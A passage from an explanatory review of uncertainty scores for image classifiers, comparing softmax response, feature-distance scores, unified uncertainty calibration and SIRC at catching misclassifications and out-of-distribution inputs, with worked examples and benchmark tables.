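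For a larger test, they used Dirty-MNIST, a mixture of standard and ambiguous digits, with clothing images as out-of-distribution inputs. They treated the ambiguous digits as the true boundary cases. To test the misclassification score, they used a set of images, exactly half of which the network had misclassified. They repeated the tests on a similar dataset made from CIFAR-10. For each category, precision is the share of flagged images that belong to it, and recall is the share of its images that the method flags.

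| Category | Dirty-MNIST, precision / recall | Dirty-CIFAR-10, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.96 |
| Boundary | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.81 / 0.98 |
| Misclassification | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.69 / 0.72 |

The method recognised the artificial categories well but was much less reliable at finding misclassified photographs. If half of the Dirty-CIFAR-10 test images were also misclassified, flagging images at random would have had a precision of 0.50.

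Sun and colleagues then used the categories to examine what other uncertainty scores flag. They tested three methods that combine several sets of predictions: deep ensembles, Bayesian neural networks, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. They didn't test the softmax response of a single network.

On Dirty-MNIST, the 5% of inputs that the ensemble was least certain about were almost all clothing. Monte Carlo dropout was poor at finding clothing and rated some of it among the most certain inputs. A likely reason is that an extreme input can produce the same prediction whichever parts of the network are switched off. After the clothing, the methods mostly flagged boundary and misclassification cases. On Dirty-CIFAR-10, the ensemble again found many out-of-distribution images early, and Monte Carlo dropout again did worst.

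So how an uncertainty score combines predictions strongly affects which inputs it flags. We can't tell from these results which inputs the plain softmax response would flag. We also can't tell how common each cause of error is in ordinary data, because the researchers chose the mixture of inputs.

A high misclassification score doesn't prove that the network is at fault either, because it measures how much an input resembles past mistakes, which may have been unavoidable. If an input has a 60/40 label, even an optimal classifier gets 40% of similar validation examples wrong, so the input will lie near many mistakes. Sun and colleagues noticed that most of the Dirty-MNIST digits in this category were hard to read. The score also averages within each group of mistakes, so a single mistake of a rare kind can count as much as a hundred of a common kind.

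Another of their experiments gives better evidence that some errors were avoidable. They took the inputs that were both boundary and misclassification cases, which had the lowest accuracy, and trained a new model on only the training examples most similar to them. On three datasets, covering forest types, handwritten digits and spam, the new linear models classified these inputs considerably better than the original ones did, until too few training examples remained.

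The new models used no additional data, so the errors they corrected came from neither ambiguity nor a lack of relevant examples. The original model was a compromise across the whole dataset and fit these inputs poorly. But linear models are especially prone to this problem, and new models may correct fewer of a deep network's errors.

### Why closeness to a boundary is not ambiguity

Sun and colleagues say a boundary case may arise because its label is ambiguous or because the training data contain confusingly similar examples from different classes. We can't tell from the features which explanation is true, because the network determines which examples look similar. If a network doesn't detect the small stroke that distinguishes some 7s from 1s, it gives clear examples of both digits nearly the same features. A clear 7 then lies close to correctly classified 1s and gets a high boundary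 score.

On Dirty-MNIST, the boundary score flagged 96% of the supposedly ambiguous test digits, although Weiss and colleagues had found that 37% of such digits were unambiguous. If the 37% also holds for the test digits, the score must have flagged about nine in ten of the clear ones. It probably depended more on the blending that produced the digits than on whether a person could read them.

To find out whether a boundary case is truly ambiguous, we need evidence from outside the network, such as labels from many people or the predictions of a different network.

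The "ambiguity" measure that Yousefzadeh proposes is even further from label ambiguity. It combines four distances in a network's feature space:

ambiguity = ((h + ε)(g + ε) / (b · s))^α

- h is the distance to the nearest class's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all of that class's training examples.
- g is the distance to the nearest training example.
- b is the distance to the nearest decision boundary.
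- s is the difference between the distances to the two nearest convex hulls.

The constants ε and α only adjust the scale. Ambiguity in this sense rises when an input is far from the training data, near a boundary, or about equally far from two classes. A clear drawing of a dog could score high because it is unfamiliar. This is intentional. Yousefzadeh defines ambiguity relative to a given model and wants a single warning for several kinds of failure.

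The distance s is meant to capture overlapping classes, but convex hulls can overlap even when the classes don't. On the number line, the "no" examples lie below 3 and above 7, so their convex hull covers almost the whole line, including every "yes" example. For a number such as 5, both hull distances are zero, so s is zero and the measure is infinite, even though anyone who knows the rule can label 5 with certainty.

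Yousefzadeh says the measure detects a considerable portion of a model's mistakes, but the paper's results section contains only a note that results are to come.

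## Whether success at catching errors reveals their cause

The softmax response is good at picking out a classifier's mistakes, and it is tempting to infer from this what causes them. The argument goes like this:

- The softmax response measures aleatoric uncertainty.
- It finds errors better than scores designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs do.
- So most errors come from ambiguous labels, and few come from unfamiliar inputs.

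Mucsányi and colleagues come close to this conclusion in a remark about CIFAR-10. A method trained to predict the network's own errors matched human disagreement best on average. They considered this reasonable because, on familiar images, aleatoric uncertainty "determines the network's correctness the most". They didn't measure the causes of the errors directly.

Pearce and colleagues showed that the softmax score also reacts to unfamiliar inputs, which casts doubt on the claim that it measures aleatoric uncertainty. Another result from Mucsányi and colleagues adds to this doubt. They measured each model's bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human label shares and the model's combined output. On ImageNet, most methods' uncertainty had a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with this bias, compared with 0.37 to 0.46 with human disagreement.

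Part of that difference is automatic, because any softmax uncertainty on a clear image counts as bias. But such uncertainty isn't aleatoric, and the high correlation suggests there is a lot of it.

### How well different scores find errors

The claim about finding errors has better support. On ImageNet, most methods that Mucsányi and colleagues tested separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC within 0.014 of that of an ordinary network's softmax output. Two evidential methods, which train a network to output a distribution over class probabilities, did considerably better, but they were less accurate classifiers and lost their advantage in comparisons at similar accuracy.

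The Mahalanobis distance separated clean ImageNet images from mildly corrupted ones better than all the other methods, but it couldn't separate correct from incorrect predictions on the clean images. This is evidence that finding errors and finding unfamiliar inputs are different tasks.

The Mahalanobis distance had an advantage at detecting corruption, though, because it was the only method that learned from examples of corrupted images, and these had the same severity as the test images. At the next severity level, ensembles overtook it, and at the two highest levels it did worse than the ordinary softmax output. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which also measures how close an image's features are to the training data, was the worst at detecting mild corruption, with an AUROC of 0.675.

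The Mahalanobis distance predicted errors better when the test set mixed clean and corrupted images, because the network misclassified corrupted images more often. So the best score for finding errors depends partly on what the test set contains. A test set from the same source as the training data has few out-of-distribution inputs for a detector to find.

In *ShiftGuard* (2026), the softmax response and softmax entropy ranked a ten-class photo classifier's predictions on familiar images almost identically, and both detected its errors with an AUROC of about 0.92. Adding a feature distance to them made detection worse. The literature review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) concludes that elaborate scores rarely beat softmax baselines at this task. It also cites a benchmark of medical images under distribution shift in which no single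 score was best throughout.

Results under distribution shift are more mixed. As Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted ImageNet images more severely, accuracy fell sharply, but the AUROC for finding errors stayed almost constant for every method except the Mahalanobis distance. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC fell along with accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot also found that a cancer detector fell further short of a perfect selective classifier when tested on tissue images from a different hospital system.

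Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for feature information that would improve on the softmax response under shift. Most feature scores added nothing, because they measured how well the image's features separated the classes, which the softmax response already reflects. It did help to take the part of an image's features that lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary, and measure how typical that part is of a class.

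The CANARY method matched or improved on the softmax response in 382 of 385 comparisons, measured by the area between the ideal and actual selective accuracy curves. It improved most on natural shifts, such as artistic renditions of ImageNet classes and the ObjectNet photographs. Some confident errors on shifted images must therefore have unusual features that the softmax response does not reflect.

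### Why the conclusion does not follow

Even if the softmax response is better at finding errors than every out-of-distribution detector, the errors need not come from ambiguity. The network can also misclassify clear, familiar images, and an out-of-distribution detector is no better suited to flagging those than ambiguous ones.

Suppose two systems each process 1,000 inputs and get 100 wrong. Their ambiguous inputs have two equally likely labels, so each system gets half of them right. Their out-of-distribution inputs belong to new classes, so every answer to them is wrong.

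| Inputs | Softmax response | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, ambiguous | 0.5 | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong, clear and familiar | 0.5 | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong, new class | 0.5 | 10 | 30 |
| Right, ambiguous | 0.5 | 80 | 10 |
| Right, clear and familiar | 0.5 | 20 | 90 |
| Right, clear and familiar | 0.99 | 800 | 800 |
| **AUROC for finding errors** | | **0.94** | **0.94** |

The softmax response detects errors equally well in both systems. Calibration can't distinguish them either, because half of each system's answers with a response of 0.5 are right. With a threshold of 0.7, each system answers 800 inputs without error. Yet ambiguity accounts for 80 of system A's errors and only 10 of system B's. Better training on the known classes could remove up to 60 of system B's errors but no more than 10 of system A's.

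The argument would work if only ambiguity could lower the softmax response and nearly all errors had a low one. System B violates the first condition, and real classifiers often violate both. Xia and Bouganis trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes, and its error rate was 19%. The softmax response distinguished these errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.904. But a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the correct predictions also accepted 52% of the wrong ones. About half of the errors therefore had scores in the same range as most correct predictions, so a low score can't explain them.

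The same experiment provides a more direct counterexample. Xia and Bouganis also gave the network images from nine datasets that contain none of its classes. The softmax response separated these from correct predictions with an average AUROC of 0.910, slightly higher than for errors on familiar classes. For frames from colonoscopy videos, the AUROC was 0.96. Any prediction for those frames was wrong because none of the network's 200 classes was correct, not because it was hard to say which one the frame belonged to. The softmax response can therefore catch errors that ambiguity between classes did not cause.

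Similarly, on ImageNet images corrupted at the highest severity, the error rate was above 75%, compared with 21.5% on clean images, so corruption caused at least 71% of the errors. The AUROC was about the same as on clean images, where corruption caused none of the errors. We also cannot tell from the AUROC how many of the extra errors came from ambiguity and how many from unfamiliarity.

### What errors on familiar images have in common

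The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that misclassified test images from familiar classes mostly don't have unusual features. Xia and Bouganis tested two feature scores that don't depend on the class probabilities. The feature norm measures the length of the feature vector, and Residual measures the size of the part of that vector outside the main directions of the training features. Across three network designs, these scores separated right from wrong predictions on familiar classes with AUROCs of 0.37 to 0.54, so they were no better than chance or misleading.

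Ambiguous images would produce this result, since the surprise measures that Weiss and colleagues tested also failed to find them. But clear images on the wrong side of the network's boundary would produce it too. In *ShiftGuard*, the most common errors were 67 dogs classified as cats and 66 cats classified as dogs. Some of those pictures may be too unclear for anyone to label. The network may also have failed to learn features that separate the two animals well.

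Near-chance error detection by feature scores is also evidence against unfamiliar inputs as the main cause of these errors. It doesn't rule them out, because feature collapse can give an unfamiliar image features similar to those of familiar images.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs first

Many systems divide the work between two scores. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, call the usual recipe reject-or-classify:

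1. Calculate an epistemic score for the input, such as its distance from the training images in feature space.
2. If the score is above a threshold, reject the input.
3. Otherwise, classify the input and treat the softmax probabilities as its aleatoric uncertainty.

Engineers often set the threshold to reject the 5% of familiar validation images with the highest epistemic scores. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) used this threshold in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?* to test whether classifiers trained on 266 ImageNet classes could detect images from 266 other classes. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz trace the reject-or-classify approach to Chow, but Chow's rule rejects inputs based on their class probabilities and has no separate epistemic score.

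Of 1,000 familiar images, the ResNet-50 described above would get about 810 right and 190 wrong. A threshold on the feature norm that rejects 40 of the right answers also rejects about 10 of the wrong ones, while a threshold on the softmax response that rejects 40 right answers rejects about 91 wrong ones. A reject-or-classify system that uses the feature norm would therefore let through nearly all the errors on familiar images and rely on users to notice their low softmax response.

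Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz identify three other problems. The epistemic score alone decides whether to reject an input, even if the input is easy to classify. The system also rejects or accepts with total confidence, however close the score is to the threshold. If the epistemic score is badly scaled, for example because it rises too slowly on unfamiliar inputs, the system does not correct it.

Their alternative, unified uncertainty calibration, treats rejection as one more class. They take a validation set of familiar images and relabel the 5% with the highest epistemic scores as "reject". They then fit a non-linear function that turns the epistemic score into a logit for this class, and apply softmax to all the logits together:

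probabilities = softmax(z₁, …, zₙ, τ(u))

Here z₁ to zₙ are the calibrated class logits, u is the epistemic score and τ is the fitted function. The system rejects an input when no class logit is larger than τ(u).

Suppose τ(u) is 3 for each of these inputs to a classifier with two classes:

| Class logits | Probabilities of the two classes | Probability of "reject" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 and 1.0 | 0.87 and 0.02 | 0.12 | Classify |
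| 2.0 and 1.8 | 0.22 and 0.18 | 0.60 | Reject |
| 5.0 and 4.9 | 0.49 and 0.44 | 0.07 | Classify |

Reject-or-classify would treat all three inputs the same way, because they have the same epistemic score. The unified method rejects only the second, whose class logits are both low. It accepts the third even though its two classes are almost tied, but reports low certainty in either class.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz used several epistemic scores to compare the methods on ImageNet. The table shows error rates for two of these scores, first with reject-or-classify and then with the unified method. For new classes, rejection is the correct answer.

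| Test images | Distance to nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 27.4% → 27.1% | 34.1% → 33.6% |
| Corrupted ImageNet | 72.7% → 73.7% | 77.1% → 77.3% |
| Artistic renditions of ImageNet classes | 81.4% → 82.1% | 87.4% → 87.4% |
| New classes that look similar (NINCO) | 73.3% → 68.2% | 30.8% → 30.4% |
| New classes that look less similar (iNaturalist) | 58.5% → 51.1% | 16.5% → 14.3% |

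The improvements are mostly on new classes. On familiar classes with a changed appearance, the unified method made little difference or did slightly worse.

These figures don't measure whether either method catches errors on known classes. If an image's correct class is on the list, the benchmark counts rejection as an error, so rejecting a prediction that would have been wrong doesn't improve the score. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz suggest that one could also relabel the network's confident mistakes on validation images as "reject", which would train the system to catch such errors, but they leave this as an open question.

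### Catching errors and new classes with one score

Xia and Bouganis want a selective classifier to reject both its errors on known classes and all inputs from new classes. They point out that a score that mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may do no harm, because the classifier doesn't need to distinguish the two groups.

On this view, ordinary benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection measure the wrong thing. They test how well a score separates new classes from all familiar images, including those the network misclassifies, so a score can do better by giving the wrong predictions more confidence. Xia and Bouganis found that the energy score did this on iNaturalist images. It beat the softmax response at the standard task, but was no better at separating new classes from correct predictions and was worse at finding errors.

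Their own method, SIRC, keeps a softmax score and lowers it only when the features are unusual. If S₁ is the softmax score, with a maximum of M, and S₂ is a feature score that is low for unusual features, the combined score is

C = −(M − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

The parameter a is three standard deviations below the average S₂ of familiar images, and b is 1 divided by the standard deviation. For an image with an average S₂, the second factor is 1.05, so the product depends almost entirely on the softmax score. For an image five standard deviations below average, the second factor is 8.39.

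If the softmax response is 0.9, the combined score is about −0.10 for the image with average features and −0.84 for the unusual one. The unusual image is ranked like an image with average features and a softmax response of 0.20. But if the softmax response is exactly 1, the combined score is zero whatever the features are, so SIRC can't catch a completely confident mistake.

The next table gives results for the ResNet-50, averaged over five training runs. The last two columns show how many inputs that should be rejected are accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions. SIRC here combines softmax entropy with Residual, and ViM is an earlier method that combines energy with Residual.

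| Score | AUROC, familiar errors | AUROC, new classes | Familiar errors accepted | New-class inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.904 | 0.910 | 52% | 43% |
| Softmax entropy | 0.901 | 0.918 | 54% | 38% |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 | 70% | 35% |
| ViM | 0.806 | 0.923 | 78% | 38% |
| Residual | 0.476 | 0.585 | 96% | 79% |
| SIRC | About 0.90 | 0.934 | 54% | 30% |

SIRC accepts fewer inputs from new classes than softmax entropy alone does, and about the same share of misclassified inputs from familiar classes. Energy and ViM also detect new classes slightly better than the softmax response, but they accept many more misclassified inputs from familiar classes.

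How much SIRC helps overall therefore depends on how common new classes are. Applying the rates in the table to 1,000 inputs gives these numbers of accepted errors:

| Inputs from new classes | Softmax response: familiar + new | SIRC: familiar + new |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 + 4 = 102 | 102 + 3 = 105 |
| 10% | 89 + 43 = 132 | 92 + 30 = 122 |
| 30% | 69 + 130 = 199 | 72 + 90 = 162 |

Xia and Bouganis found the same pattern when they varied the share of new-class inputs and the relative weight given to the two kinds of mistake. The softmax response did best when errors on familiar classes dominated, and SIRC improved on it most consistently as new classes became more important. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) criticises their evaluation for treating familiar and out-of-distribution data separately. The AUROCs do treat them separately, but when Xia and Bouganis varied the shares,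 they measured the combined risk on a mixture of both.

Adding feature information in SIRC removed new-class errors and almost no errors on familiar classes, so its gains are some evidence about causes. If a similar addition removed many errors from a system in use, a good share of that system's errors would probably come from inputs with unusual features. But the researchers chose the share of new-class inputs in these experiments, so the size of the gain can't show how common such errors are in practice.

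A lack of gain would be weaker evidence. Residual separated the colonoscopy frames from correct predictions with an AUROC of only 0.38, so it usually scored the frames as more ordinary than photographs the network had classified correctly. A system that received many such frames would make many out-of-distribution errors, and adding Residual would barely help detect them.
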